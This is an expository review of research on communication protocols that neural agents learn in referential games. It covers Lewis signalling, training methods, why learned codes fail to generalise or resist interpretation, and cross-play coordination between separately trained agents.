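# Communication protocols learned in referential games: why they break and resist interpretation, and whether human-like structure helps

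## Referential games and the protocols agents learn in them

A referential game has two players, a sender and a receiver, who win or lose together. The sender sees a target object and sends a message. The receiver sees several candidate objects and has to pick out the target using only the message. Researchers in artificial intelligence have neural networks learn such games from scratch, without any human language, using symbols that initially mean nothing. After some thousands of rounds, a pair of networks will often win nearly every time, so the messages must carry information. The pair's protocol is the mapping it has learned from what the sender sees to a message, and from the message to what the receiver does. Much of the literature calls this protocol an emergent language.

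*Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviews 181 publications on the subject. It places the field's surge between 2016 and 2018, when researchers moved from hand-built simulations of the origins of language to agents that learn by trial and error. One basic aim of the newer work is a code that agents could use with people as well as with each other.

### Lewis's signalling game

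The philosopher David Lewis introduced the game in *Convention* (1969), a book about how words could have their meanings by convention. Bertrand Russell had already remarked that people without speech could hardly have held a meeting to settle what to call a cow, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts. Lewis therefore looked for an account of convention that needed no agreement, explicit or tacit.

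*Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) describes the model. The sender observes the state of the world but can only produce signs, while the receiver can act but sees only the signs. The sender's rule maps states to signs, the receiver's rule maps signs to acts, and both players' payoffs depend on which act is paired with which state. Lewis's example was Paul Revere's lantern code, in which the sexton of a Boston church was to hang one lantern if the British came by land and two if by sea. The two rules form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither man could do better by changing his own rule alone.

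*Convention for One* (2026) describes the smallest signaling game, which has two states, two signals and two acts. Both players get a payoff of 1 when the act matches the state and 0 otherwise. Either signal can stand for either state as long as both players make the same assignment, just as Paul Revere's code would have worked equally well with two lanterns for land and one for sea. A receiver whose assignment is the opposite of the sender's gets every round wrong.

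In some equilibria, the signal carries no information. Suppose the sexton hangs one lantern whatever he sees. Revere then learns nothing from it, so his best reply is some all-purpose defence, and again neither man gains by changing his strategy alone. Game theorists call this pooling. With three or more states, the sender can also pool some states and keep others distinct, and such partly informative codes also appear in trained networks.

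Lewis assumed rational players who knew a lot about each other. The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed in 1996 that natural selection can produce the same kind of signalling in organisms with little or no psychology. Reinforcement learning, in which an individual learns by trial and error, can also produce it, and neural networks learn to signal this way.

### The neural version and a four-object example

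In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues, 2018), a program draws a target and some distractors (wrong candidates). The sender network sees only the target, turns it into a list of numbers, and uses that list to produce a message one symbol at a time until it emits a stop symbol or reaches a maximum length. The receiver network turns the message and each candidate into separate lists of numbers, then points to the candidate whose list best matches the message's. The reward is 1 if the receiver points to the target and 0 otherwise. The two networks share no weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and this reward is their only supervision.

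A toy example has four objects: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. Each message is two symbols long, and each symbol is a or b, so there are four possible messages, one for each object. Here are two ways agents could assign them.

| Object | Compositional code | Holistic code |
|---|---|---|
| red circle | aa | aa |
| red square | ab | ba |
| blue circle | ba | bb |
| blue square | bb | ab |

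In the compositional code, the first symbol gives the colour (a for red, b for blue) and the second gives the shape (a for circle, b for square). The meaning of the message follows from the meanings of its parts and their arrangement. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) traces this property to the principle named after the logician Gottlob Frege. In a holistic code, each message stands for a whole object and its parts mean nothing. The code in the right-hand column is as close to holistic as such a small game allows. Its first symbol doesn't give the colour or shape by itself, since an initial a goes with a circle if the object is red and a square if it is blue. Its second symbol still tracks colour. With four messages for four objects, every one-to-one code has at least one symbol that tracks colour or shape, though larger games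 don't have this limit.

There are 24 ways to pair the four messages with the four objects. All 24 win every round and so earn the same reward, but only eight are compositional in the sense of the middle column. Compositionality saves memory, but only at larger scales. For ten colours and ten shapes, a compositional code needs 20 symbol meanings, while a holistic code needs 100 separate messages.

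The main variant is the reconstruction game, in which the receiver has no candidates to choose from and must rebuild the target from the message. Sender and receiver then resemble the two halves of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then restores it, except that the compressed form here is a message of discrete symbols. A referential game can demand less of the sender, because the message only has to distinguish the target from the distractors present. Suppose a sender reports colour and ignores shape. With one randomly chosen distractor, the receiver still wins five rounds in six, because two of the three possible distractors differ from the target in colour and the third leaves an even guess. With all three other objects as distractors, or in a reconstruction game, the same sender succeeds only half the time.

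Of the 34 main studies that Bailey and colleagues tabulate, 22 use some form of referential game and ten use a reconstruction game. One study uses both, and three place the agents in an interactive environment instead. The number of distractors ranges from zero to thousands. When there are none, the receiver judges whether the single object it sees is the target.

### Training through discrete symbols

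Both networks learn by gradient descent. After each batch of games, a program calculates how a tiny change in each weight would have changed the score, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that improves the score. This is straightforward for the receiver, but for the sender the calculation stops at the message because symbols are discrete. A slight change in the sender's weights either leaves the symbol the same or switches it to another, so there is no gradient to follow.

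One way round this is REINFORCE, a learning rule that dates from 1992. The sender's output is a set of probabilities over symbols, and the program draws a message from them at random. It then estimates the direction in which to move the sender's weights as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,R(m)\,\nabla \log p(m \mid t)\,\big],$$

where $t$ is the target, $m$ the message, $p(m \mid t)$ the probability that the sender gave to that message, and $R(m)$ the reward that followed. In words, a message that won becomes more probable for that target. Researchers usually subtract the average recent reward first, so that a message that lost becomes less probable. Suppose that, early in training on the four-object game, the sender sees the red square and happens to draw ba, and the receiver happens to point to the red square. The pairing of ba with the red square gains a little ground, and an accident has begun to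 harden into a convention.

The method's weakness is noise. In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, Havrylov and Titov (2017) allowed messages of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000. That makes roughly 10<sup>56</sup> possible messages, of which a program can sample only a tiny fraction. The receiver also changes during training, so a message that succeeds at one point may fail later.

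Their alternative was to put a slope where the jump had been. In the Gumbel-softmax method the sender's output at each position is a blend of all the symbols, in which symbol $k$ has the weight

$$\tilde{w}_k = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_k + g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_i \exp\big((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}.$$

Here $p_k$ is the sender's probability for the symbol and $g_k$ is noise that keeps the choice random. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharp the blend is, and as it falls towards zero the blend turns into a single symbol. Because the blend varies smoothly with the weights, gradients pass through it. But a blend of real numbers can carry far more information than one symbol, and networks trained on blends may do worse when they have to use symbols. Havrylov and Titov found that success fell by up to 20% after that switch. The straight-through version fixes this by giving the receiver only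 the top-scoring symbol at each position and using the blend solely to compute the gradient, so the gradient deliberately doesn't match the message.

The resulting gradient is biased, but apparently not by enough to matter, since after 400 updates it was within 90 degrees of the true gradient more than 99% of the time. REINFORCE usually needed five times as many updates to converge and did better only when messages were one symbol long. The straight-through method has since become more common. Of the 34 studies in the table by Bailey and colleagues, 16 use it, 11 use REINFORCE, and the rest combine methods or use another one.

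### What the experimenter chooses

The experimenter chooses the size of the vocabulary (the set of available symbols), the maximum message length and the form of the input, and these choices strongly affect the protocol. Lazaridou and colleagues varied message length in a game with five candidates and at most 100 symbols. The objects were everyday concepts such as *cat* and *sofa*, 363 of them in training, each represented by a list of 573 yes-or-no attributes (has a tail, has wheels). With messages of at most two symbols, the sender used only 31 different messages, about one for every 11 concepts, and the pair still scored 92.0%. A limit of five symbols brought 293 messages and 98.2%, and a limit of ten brought 355 messages and 98.5%. Two positions with 100 symbols allow 10,000 combinations, so capacity did not explain why the sender used so few short messages. They attribute this to the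 difficulty of exploring so many options and to the fact that the agents can already win most rounds when some concepts share a message.

In a second set of experiments, the same team replaced attribute lists, which already separate an object's properties, with raw pixels of simple computer-generated scenes. Each scene showed one coloured solid on a plain floor, and the game changed slightly from one training run to the next. With 19 distractors, the agents succeeded 93.7% of the time using 1,068 distinct messages, whose beginnings and ends gave the object's horizontal and vertical position. With a single distractor, success was almost the same at 93.2%, but the sender used only 13 messages, which were almost unrelated to the objects' attributes. When sender and receiver saw the object in different places, which made absolute position useless, the sender used eight messages that mostly described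 colour. Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that such protocols overfit to the particular game and become "specialized ad-hoc naming conventions". Because each protocol came from fresh training on a modified game, the experiment shows how closely protocols follow their training conditions, but only suggests that a finished protocol would break if those conditions changed afterwards.

### What the founding studies hoped for

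The neural studies that started this line of work had a goal beyond success in the game. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, described their central problem as how to design environments that foster a language "portable to new situations and to new communication partners", especially people. In their game, sender and receiver both saw two photographs, drawn from 463 concepts, and the sender sent one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. In the main experiments the pairs succeeded 99 to 100% of the time. One of the two sender designs reached 99% with only two symbols, which roughly separated living from non-living things. This strategy works well when there are only two pictures to tell apart, but two such broad categories are far from a general vocabulary.

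Havrylov and Titov, whose ultimate goal was communication in natural language, moved to sequences of symbols because these can be compositional. They also made the task harder by using 127 distractors that the sender never saw. They inspected some of the messages and found that one symbol in first position appeared in messages about pictures of animals, while the same symbol in third position matched no recognisable category. They read this as a hierarchical code with "a degree of compositionality". A reviewer for NIPS 2017, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, wrote that the evidence was too thin and that the claim "should be toned down".

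The most language-like result came from Mordatch and Abbeel (2018), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*. Their agents moved around a simulated two-dimensional world with coloured landmarks. Each had a private goal, such as getting another agent to go to a certain landmark, and all of them shared one reward. The vocabulary had 20 symbols, and a penalty pushed the agents to use fewer. The agents learned to send streams such as GOTO, GREEN, with separate symbols for the action, the landmark and, when there were enough agents to cause ambiguity, the agent addressed. The researchers added the English labels by hand after training. The structure depended on the set-up, and no landmark symbol formed when the world held only one landmark. Mordatch and Abbeel hoped to add exposure to human language later, so that the agents' codes would be compatible with human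 use.

Large language models have since learned fluent English from human text, and the agents in these games remain tiny by comparison, mostly with fewer than six million weights. Bailey and colleagues nevertheless see three reasons to continue this research. Models this small run on consumer hardware, so researchers without expensive computers can do useful work with them. Agents that start with no language can also reveal which pressures produce compositional structure, which language models cannot do because they absorb that structure from their training text. Finally, they expect such agents to have better prospects for safe and interpretable AI, because a cooperative reward encourages informative and truthful messages. That expectation needs care, since agents are rewarded for informing their training partner, whether or not anybody else can follow the messages. Peters and colleagues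 accept that encouraging communication will not by itself produce a language with the characteristics of a natural one.

### The argument in three premises

Much of the later research responds to the gap between these hopes and the codes that networks learn. Its reasoning rests on three premises.

1. Protocols learned in referential games fail outside their training setting. They fail with new inputs, on new tasks and with new partners, and people cannot read them.
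2. They fail because they lack the structure of human language, such as meanings built from parts, word-like units and sensitivity to context. This is a claim about causes, and it has rivals. The sender may have latched onto shortcut features of the training images, for example. Or the code may simply be a different one from the partner's: if one agent uses the compositional code above and the other uses it with a and b swapped, both codes are perfectly compositional and the receiver gets every object wrong.
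3. Giving the protocols that structure would repair the failures. Even if missing structure is part of the cause, this needs evidence of its own, because a training method that makes messages look more like language need not make them work better with a new object, a new task or a stranger.

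## Failure on new inputs and new tasks

Researchers use "generalisation" for at least three different tests of a trained pair of agents. The first uses unseen inputs of the same kind, such as a blue square after training on other blue things and other squares. The second uses a different kind of input, such as scenes with two objects after training on scenes with one. The third changes the game, so that agents that learned to pick one picture out of two must pick one out of a hundred, or describe a whole category. A protocol can pass one of these tests and fail another, and a remedy for one failure may not help with the others.

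### Unseen inputs of the same kind

Learned protocols generalize to new inputs fairly often. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) found that agents can refer to unseen combinations of familiar attributes if the space of possible inputs is large enough. Agents have trouble generalizing when training covers only a small fraction of that space. In *Emergent Communication*, Rita, Tallec and colleagues (2022) traced this problem to one part of the training objective.

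Their main analysis uses the reconstruction game, and they prove that a similar split holds for referential games. The receiver answers a message $m$ with a probability $\rho(x \mid m)$ for every possible object $x$. Both agents try to minimise the average of $-\log \rho(x \mid m)$ for the true target, which is 0 when the receiver gives the target a probability of 1 and grows as that probability shrinks. For any fixed sender there is a best possible receiver, which follows from Bayes' rule:

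$$\rho^*(x \mid m) = \frac{p(x)\,\pi(m \mid x)}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,\pi(m \mid x')}.$$

Here $p(x)$ is how often object $x$ comes up, and $\pi(m \mid x)$ is the probability that the sender uses $m$ for it. A real receiver falls short of this ideal. Adding and subtracting $\log \rho^*$ inside the average splits the loss in two:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \rho(x \mid m)\big] = H(X \mid M) + \mathbb{E}_m\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho^*(\cdot \mid m)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot \mid m)\big).$$

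The information term, $H(X \mid M)$, measures how uncertain the target remains after the message, even for the best receiver. It is zero when every message is used for only one object. The other term, the co-adaptation term, measures how far the actual receiver's reading of the messages is from the best reading.

In the four-object game, if the sender reports only colour, even the best receiver is left with two equally likely objects. The information term is then one bit, and the co-adaptation term is zero if the receiver gives each of the two a probability of one half. If the sender has a separate message for each object but the receiver still gives the target a probability of only one half, the information term is zero and the co-adaptation term is one bit. The two pairs have the same loss, but the first has an ambiguous code and the second has a clear code that the receiver hasn't learned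 to read.

Either the information term or the co-adaptation term can overfit, becoming small on the training objects but staying large on others. To find out which one does, Rita and colleagues built a million objects, with six attributes of ten values each, and trained agents on 4,000 of them. They then froze both agents and trained a fresh receiver on the sender's messages until it stopped improving. The fresh receiver's loss estimates the information term, and the original receiver's extra loss estimates the co-adaptation term. The information term fell to about zero on both training and unseen objects. The co-adaptation term kept falling on the training objects but rose on the unseen ones.

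The sender gives a new object its own message, but the trained receiver misreads it. Messages had up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of ten, which allows billions of messages for a million objects. A sender can therefore give almost every object a distinct message even if its code is barely systematic. A receiver can memorise what 4,000 unsystematic messages mean, but that won't help it interpret the message for a new object.

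Removing the co-adaptation term from the sender's objective lowered accuracy on unseen objects by about 15 points, presumably because having to suit a receiver that is still learning pushes the sender towards a learnable code. Preventing the receiver from memorising helped. After every update of the sender, the researchers replaced the receiver with a new one and trained it only until its results on a separate set of objects stopped improving. The share of attributes that a receiver got right on unseen objects rose from 58% to 95%. Topographic similarity, the correlation between distances among meanings and distances among their messages, rose from 0.22 to 0.39. Both accuracy figures come from a new receiver that was also stopped early, so the gain is due at least partly to the sender's code.

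Results depended heavily on how long the receiver trained between sender updates. Receivers trained for fewer than 50 steps learned too little, and those trained for more than 250 overfitted. The usual method, in which one receiver trains continuously alongside the sender, did about as badly as the most overtrained receivers. Retraining a receiver after each update takes a lot of computation, but two ordinary adjustments to the receiver (a penalty on large weights and the removal of a normalisation step) together reached 87%.

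Overfitting of this kind explains only part of the failure, at least for photographs. In a referential game with images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, ordinary agents reached 96% after training on the full set and 51% after training on a hundredth of it. With the early-stopping receiver, agents trained on the smaller set still reached only 64%.

### Photographs, random noise and what the symbols stand for

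A pair of agents can succeed on new photographs even if its symbols don't stand for anything the photographs show. The main evidence is *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018), which rebuilt the game of Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni in which both agents see two photographs and the sender sends one symbol. Bouchacourt and Baroni used the same 463 concepts, with 100 training photographs for each and a vocabulary of 100 symbols, and trained 100 pairs from different random starting weights. An image-recognition network first turned each photograph into a list of 4,096 numbers, and each agent learned its own representation of that list. Ninety-six pairs learned the game, meaning they won at least 80% of validation rounds.

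Two agents' representations can have different formats, so they can't be compared number by number. Bouchacourt and Baroni instead calculated how similar every two images were in the sender's representations, did the same for the receiver, and correlated the two sets of similarities. A score of 1 means that both agents rank all pairs of images in the same order of similarity. In the pairs of agents that learned the game, sender and receiver scored 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 each with the input. In the four pairs that failed, they scored 0.39 with each other and were closer to the input, at 0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver.

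The researchers had expected the opposite, because the input lists already separate the concepts well and the agents could have kept that structure. Instead, photographs of the same concept became less alike inside the agents. On a normalised scale, average similarity within a concept fell from 1.94 in the input to 0.57 in the sender. The similarity between two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 to −0.27, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. This is evidence against the explanation that the agents had only dropped distinctions they never needed, such as those between one dog and another, since that should have made photographs of the same concept more alike.

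Lazaridou's team had also designed a harder version, in which the receiver sees different photographs of the same two concepts, so the agents can't rely on details of a shared picture. Only 19 of Bouchacourt and Baroni's 100 pairs learned it. Their representations drifted too, scoring 0.90 when the two agents were compared with each other, but 0.40 and 0.37 when each was compared with the input. The researchers then tested the best pair from each version on both games and on lists of random numbers, which depict nothing. The table gives the percentage of rounds won, where guessing would win 50%.

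| Trained with | Tested on same photographs | Tested on different photographs | Tested on random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100 | 72 | 95 |
| Different photographs | 98 | 83 | 87 |

Words for concepts such as beavers and bayonets should be of little use for describing random numbers, so the noise result suggests that the symbols track low-level numerical properties of the input. It doesn't prove this on its own, because a network that sorted photographs into concepts would also assign each noise list to some concept, and two lists would often be assigned to different ones. The noise result is convincing mainly in combination with the scrambled similarities, which show that the agents had largely lost what two avocados have in common.

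Bouchacourt and Baroni also asked whether the sender names the target or compares it with the other input. They took 1,000 pairs of noise lists and made each list in a pair the target in turn. The sender's most probable symbol changed in more than 99% of the pairs, which they took as a sign of comparison. But the symbol has to change under any code that wins the game, even one that gives each input its own name. The receiver sees the same two inputs both times, so if the symbol stayed the same, the receiver would make the same choice and be wrong one of the two times.

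Results with small vocabularies are better evidence that the agents compare the two pictures. Bouchacourt and Baroni saw the same patterns with as few as two symbols, and one sender in the original study reached 99% accuracy with two. If the two symbols stood for fixed categories, such as living and non-living, two random pictures would fall into the same category at least half the time. The receiver would then have to guess, so the pair could win at most 75% of rounds. To reach 99%, the sender must choose its symbol based on both pictures, so the symbol means something closer to "the more animal-like of the two". Such a comparison works on almost any two inputs that differ, including noise, without identifying what either one shows.

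Agents can also succeed on noise when the sender sees only the target. Kouwenhoven's thesis *Collaborative meaning-making* (2025), whose chapter on this subject first appeared as a joint paper in 2024, repeated the experiment with this setup and a newer vision network. The agents still did well above chance on noise, and their representations again converged on each other while drifting away from the input. Kouwenhoven then added a training penalty that kept both agents' representations close to the input. The drift stopped, but the agents still beat chance on noise, so success on noise is a poor sign of drift. Preventing drift also didn't improve their performance on Winoground, a set of image pairs that show the same things in different relations, such as a tree that has smashed into a car and a car that has smashed into a tree.

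### Why a winning code can group unrelated things

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, explain with a proof how agents can win a referential game with messages that capture nothing meaningful. When there are fewer messages than inputs, several inputs must share a message. They call a protocol semantically consistent if two inputs that share a message are, on average, closer to each other than two inputs drawn at random. Equivalently, the variance of the inputs within a message must on average be smaller than the variance of all inputs:

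$$\mathbb{E}_m\big[\mathrm{Var}(X \mid m)\big] < \mathrm{Var}(X).$$

Consider a referential game with one randomly drawn distractor and a receiver that makes perfect use of the messages. This receiver has to guess only when the distractor happens to have the same message as the target. The probability of that is

$$\sum_m P(m)^2,$$

where $P(m)$ is how often the sender uses message $m$. The sum depends on the frequencies of the messages and on nothing else. It is smallest when all messages are equally frequent, so a sender that spreads the inputs evenly over the messages is optimal even if it assigns them at random. With more distractors the formula is longer, but it still contains only frequencies.

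In the reconstruction game, the best receiver answers each message with the average of the inputs that share it. The loss, measured as squared distance from the target, is then

$$\sum_m P(m)\,\mathrm{Var}(X \mid m),$$

which is small only if the inputs behind each message lie close together. It follows that every optimal protocol in this game is semantically consistent, provided that the sender is able to learn at least one consistent protocol.

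The counterexample in the proof uses six messages, and its inputs are the whole numbers from −6 to 6 without zero. Suppose the sender uses one message for 1 and −1, another for 2 and −2, and so on. The distractor then shares the target's message one time in six, and the receiver has to guess, so the agents win 11 rounds out of 12. No code with six messages can do better. But the average of each pair of numbers is 0, which is also the average of all the numbers, so a receiver that tries to rebuild the target does best by answering 0 every time. Its average squared error is 15.2, the same as if it had received no message. If the sender instead groups neighbours, such as 1 with 2 and −1 with −2, the referential score stays at 11 out of 12 and the reconstruction error falls to 0.25.

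The early-stopping remedy of Rita and colleagues doesn't address this problem, because a pair with a perfectly adapted receiver can still group opposites together. However, the theorem shows only that inconsistent codes can be optimal in a referential game, and real networks may not learn them. It also assumes a receiver of unlimited ability and treats distance between inputs as a measure of difference in meaning, which is doubtful for raw pixels.

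Ben Zion and colleagues trained agents on images of single coloured shapes, some to reconstruct the image and others to pick it out from 40 distractors in a referential game. Their baseline shuffled the images between messages while keeping the number of images per message the same. Compared with this baseline, the variance within messages was 48% lower for the reconstruction agents and 18% lower for the referential agents. On handwritten digits, the reductions were 64% and 31%. The referential agents thus grouped similar images together more than the theory requires, but much less than the reconstruction agents did. The theory also implies that referential agents gain from using many different messages, but they used fewer than the reconstruction agents (402 against 2,524 on the digits). On the shapes, the reconstruction agents' more consistent messages were worse for identifying the target.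 When the researchers picked the candidate nearest to the rebuilt image, they found the target 32% of the time, against 62% for agents trained on the referential game.

### When the game changes

A new game is a hard test because agents tend to send little information beyond what the training game requires. Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2020) found in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* that, under common training procedures, messages carry close to the minimum information about the input needed to succeed. A more demanding game then requires information that the sender never learned to send.

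Guo, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Inductive Bias and Language Expressivity in Emergent Communication*, separated this effect from the original receiver's habits. They trained agents on 216 objects with three attributes, some in a referential game with one distractor and others in a reconstruction game. They then trained new receivers on each finished code, for both games. In the referential game, new receivers did equally well with either code, but in the reconstruction game they did clearly better with the code from that game.

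The number of distractors in training also affects how well a code transfers to other games. In a larger experiment, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Expressivity of Emergent Languages is a Trade-off between Contextual Complexity and Unpredictability*, used 10,000 objects and trained pairs in referential games with 2 to 10,000 candidates. They recorded each pair's full list of objects and messages, trained a new receiver on 90% of the list in each of the other games, and tested it on the remaining 10%. For every game, including the easiest, the best codes came from training with 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 candidates, and the worst came from the two-candidate game.

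Candidate sets of intermediate size produced the best codes because set size affects two pressures on the sender. A larger set is more likely to include an object very similar to the target, which forces the sender to give more detail. Distractors that change from round to round also push the sender to give information that is useful whatever the other candidates are, but this pressure weakens as the set grows. If the set holds $|C|$ of the $|X|$ objects, the expected share of new candidates in the next round is $1 - |C|/|X|$, which is nearly 1 with two candidates and zero when every round includes all 10,000 objects. Codes trained with candidate sets that stayed fixed throughout training did worse than their counterparts with changing sets, and larger fixed sets were always better.

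They also found what they call message type collapse. With the usual training objective and 2 to 100 candidates, the sender used fewer than 500 different messages for 10,000 objects, so on average at least 20 objects shared each message. This fits Lazaridou and colleagues' finding that a sender uses far fewer messages when there is only one distractor.

### Communicating about sets of objects

Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, made a more radical change to the training game. They argue that a game about one object in a shared picture rewards accidental patterns in that picture, so they had agents communicate about whole sets. They compared three games, each with ten targets and ten distractors in the version that used simple coloured shapes (a dataset called ShapeWorld):

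- In the reference game, all ten targets are copies of one image, and sender and receiver see the same images.
- In the set reference game, the targets are different images that fit one concept, such as ten different red triangles, and both agents see the same images.
- In the concept game, the sender and the receiver see different examples of the concept.

Adjusted mutual information measures how well messages line up with concepts. It is the information that messages and concepts share, minus the amount a random pairing would show, rescaled so that 0 is chance level and 1 is a perfect match. On ShapeWorld, the score was 0.04 in the reference game, 0.59 in the set reference game and 0.66 in the concept game. Senders in the concept game usually sent the same five-symbol message for red triangles, while senders in the reference game sent many different ones.

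Over the same three games, accuracy on unseen concepts fell from 98% to 87% and then 75%. The drop doesn't mean that the codes got worse in that order, because the tests were different. The reference game had 30 concepts, each a colour plus a shape. The other games had 312, including ones like "blue or rectangle" that make sense only for a set. It is fairer to compare all the agents on the same games. The next table gives accuracy on ShapeWorld when Mu and Goodman moved agents to another game without further training. Guessing would again give 50%.

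| Trained in | Tested in reference game | Tested in set reference game | Tested in concept game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference game | 98 | 56 | 50 |
| Set reference game | 91 | 90 | 90 |
| Concept game | 83 | 83 | 82 |

Agents from the reference game were at or near chance in the set reference game and the concept game, even though Mu and Goodman tested them only on the 30 kinds of concept that the reference game also uses. Agents from the two set games did transfer to the reference game, though they scored 7 to 15 points lower than specialists. On photographs of birds, where the concept is a species, the pattern was similar but weaker. Reference-game agents scored 64% in the set reference game and 56% in the concept game, while agents from those games scored 85% and 82% in the reference game. Adjusted mutual information for birds also rose much less, from 0.05 to 0.17 and 0.26.

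Mu and Goodman also found that adding more targets made messages more systematic for both birds and shapes. With only one target, giving the sender and receiver separate pictures, as Lazaridou's team had done, made messages more systematic for birds but not for shapes. Milder changes to the game can help too. Rodríguez Luna and Hupkes (2020), in *Internal and external pressures on language emergence*, varied the position, brightness and frequency of the objects in the images, and got messages with more high-level conceptual content and better generalisation.

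### Harder tests in 2026

All of these remedies act during training, so the experimenter has to know in advance what the agents will face. In *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts*, Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah (2026) trained agents with 31 distractors and messages of three or four symbols, then tested them with 99 distractors under both familiar and harder conditions. Agents trained with REINFORCE on images of one handwritten digit scored 86.9% on such images and 25.7% on images of two digits. On ImageNet photographs, the score fell from 85.8% to 30.9% when all the candidates belonged to one class, since a message meaning roughly "dog" can identify the target among cars and aeroplanes but not among other dogs. Scores fell by similar amounts with the straight-through method, and forcing the fixed senders to produce longer messages didn't repair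 the loss.

Some of this drop occurs because photographs from one class are hard for anyone to tell apart. But some of it comes from the sender's fixed way of producing messages, as Samiei and colleagues showed by recovering part of the loss without changing the receiver. Their sender first learns a code by playing the game with itself, which gives it an internal reader of its own messages. At test time, it drafts a message, checks whether the internal reader would pick the target from the candidates, and adjusts its message generator over many small steps before sending a message. This raised accuracy from 43.9% to 71.1% on the single-class photographs and from 48.1% to 59.4% on the two-digit images.

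The adapting sender has an advantage because it can use the actual distractors. A variant that adapts to a pool of unlabelled test images instead of the particular candidates came close, with 69.4% and 56.9%. The method is slow. On the digits, adapting to the candidates took about 44 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.15 for the same sender without adaptation. It also has an overfitting problem similar to the one Rita and colleagues found. The internal reader only approximates the real receiver, and after too many adjustment steps accuracy falls again because the sender has tailored its messages to the internal reader.

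## Arbitrary codes and unfamiliar partners

Every test so far has paired agents that trained together or given a new receiver time to learn the sender's code. A sender and a receiver from separate training runs usually fail at once if they have no time to practise together, even on objects both have seen thousands of times. This can happen without a flaw in either code, because many codes are equally good and each run settles on its own.

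### Why reward cannot single out one code

Write $s(x)$ for the message that the sender sends for object $x$, and $r(m)$ for the object that the receiver picks when it gets message $m$. Now take any reshuffling $\sigma$ of the messages, such as one that swaps aa with bb and leaves the others alone. If the sender applies $\sigma$ to everything it sends and the receiver undoes it before reading, the receiver picks

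$$r\big(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(s(x)))\big) = r(s(x)),$$

which is the same object as before. The reward is the same too, so reward gives training no reason to prefer one of these codes to another. The random starting weights and the accidents of early rounds decide.

In the four-object game, this reasoning links all 24 one-to-one codes. Suppose that two pairs train separately and that each is equally likely to end up with any of the 24. Fix the first pair's code and compare it with every code the second pair might have. Nine of them give all four objects a different message from the first pair's, eight agree with it on exactly one object, six agree on two, and only one agrees on all four. The average number of agreements is

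$$\frac{8 \cdot 1 + 6 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 4}{24} = 1.$$

A sender from one run and a receiver from the other therefore get one object in four right on average, the same as if the receiver guessed. The average is still one object if both pairs learn compositional codes. It is also one object in larger games, so with 100 objects and 100 messages, a sender and receiver from different runs succeed 1% of the time on average.

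Real networks may not learn all 24 codes equally often, since some kinds may be easier to learn. But a network that treats its symbols alike at the start can't favour a over b, so two runs can still end up with those letters swapped.

### Self-play and cross-play

In self-play, agents train together and then take the test together. In cross-play, the test pairs agents from separate runs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of two runs $A$ and $B$ as

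$$\mathrm{XP}(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(A_1,B_2) + J(B_1,A_2)\big],$$

where $J$ is the average reward, $A_1$ is the first player from run $A$ (here the sender) and $B_2$ is the second player from run $B$ (here the receiver). Researchers usually train several runs that differ only in their random seed, average this score over all pairs of runs, and subtract it from the average self-play score. A large gap means that the agents rely on conventions private to their run.

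Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, made this test a research goal. In their setting, several designers build agents independently, agreeing beforehand at most on a learning method and not on the strategies it produces. The agents then meet once, with no chance to adapt. Success under these conditions is called zero-shot coordination, or zero-shot communication when the task is only to communicate. Kim (2026), in *Drawing with Strangers*, uses the term zero-shot mutual intelligibility for separately trained groups.

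Training runs that differ only in their random seed are a convenient substitute for agents from different designers, and Wolski and colleagues tested whether they are a good one. They trained 22 versions of one method, varying details such as the type of network and the learning-rate schedule, and kept the 11 that played competently. In Yokai, a cooperative game, partners from the same version but different seeds scored 4.89 on average, and partners from different versions scored 4.85. The similar scores suggest that the substitute is reasonable, but the test covered only one game and one method.

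### Other-play and the lever game

Wolski's team tested a method called other-play, which Hu and colleagues introduced with a game about levers. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same one, both get the points it is worth, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

A pair trained by self-play learns to pull the same 1-point lever and scores 1. Nothing distinguishes the nine 1-point levers, so another pair probably learned a different one. Agents from different pairs match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. They would do better with the 0.9 lever, the only one they can both single out, but self-play agents never learn to pull it.

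Other-play changes the training objective to

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\; J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big),$$

where $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' strategies and $\phi$ is a relabelling drawn at random from the game's symmetries, meaning the relabellings that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged. In practice, the training program shows each agent its own randomly relabelled version of the game in every episode. An agent that pulls "the third lever" then finds that its partner's third lever is often another one. A 1-point lever earns 0.11 under this objective, while the 0.9 lever has no look-alikes and earns 0.9, so training finds it.

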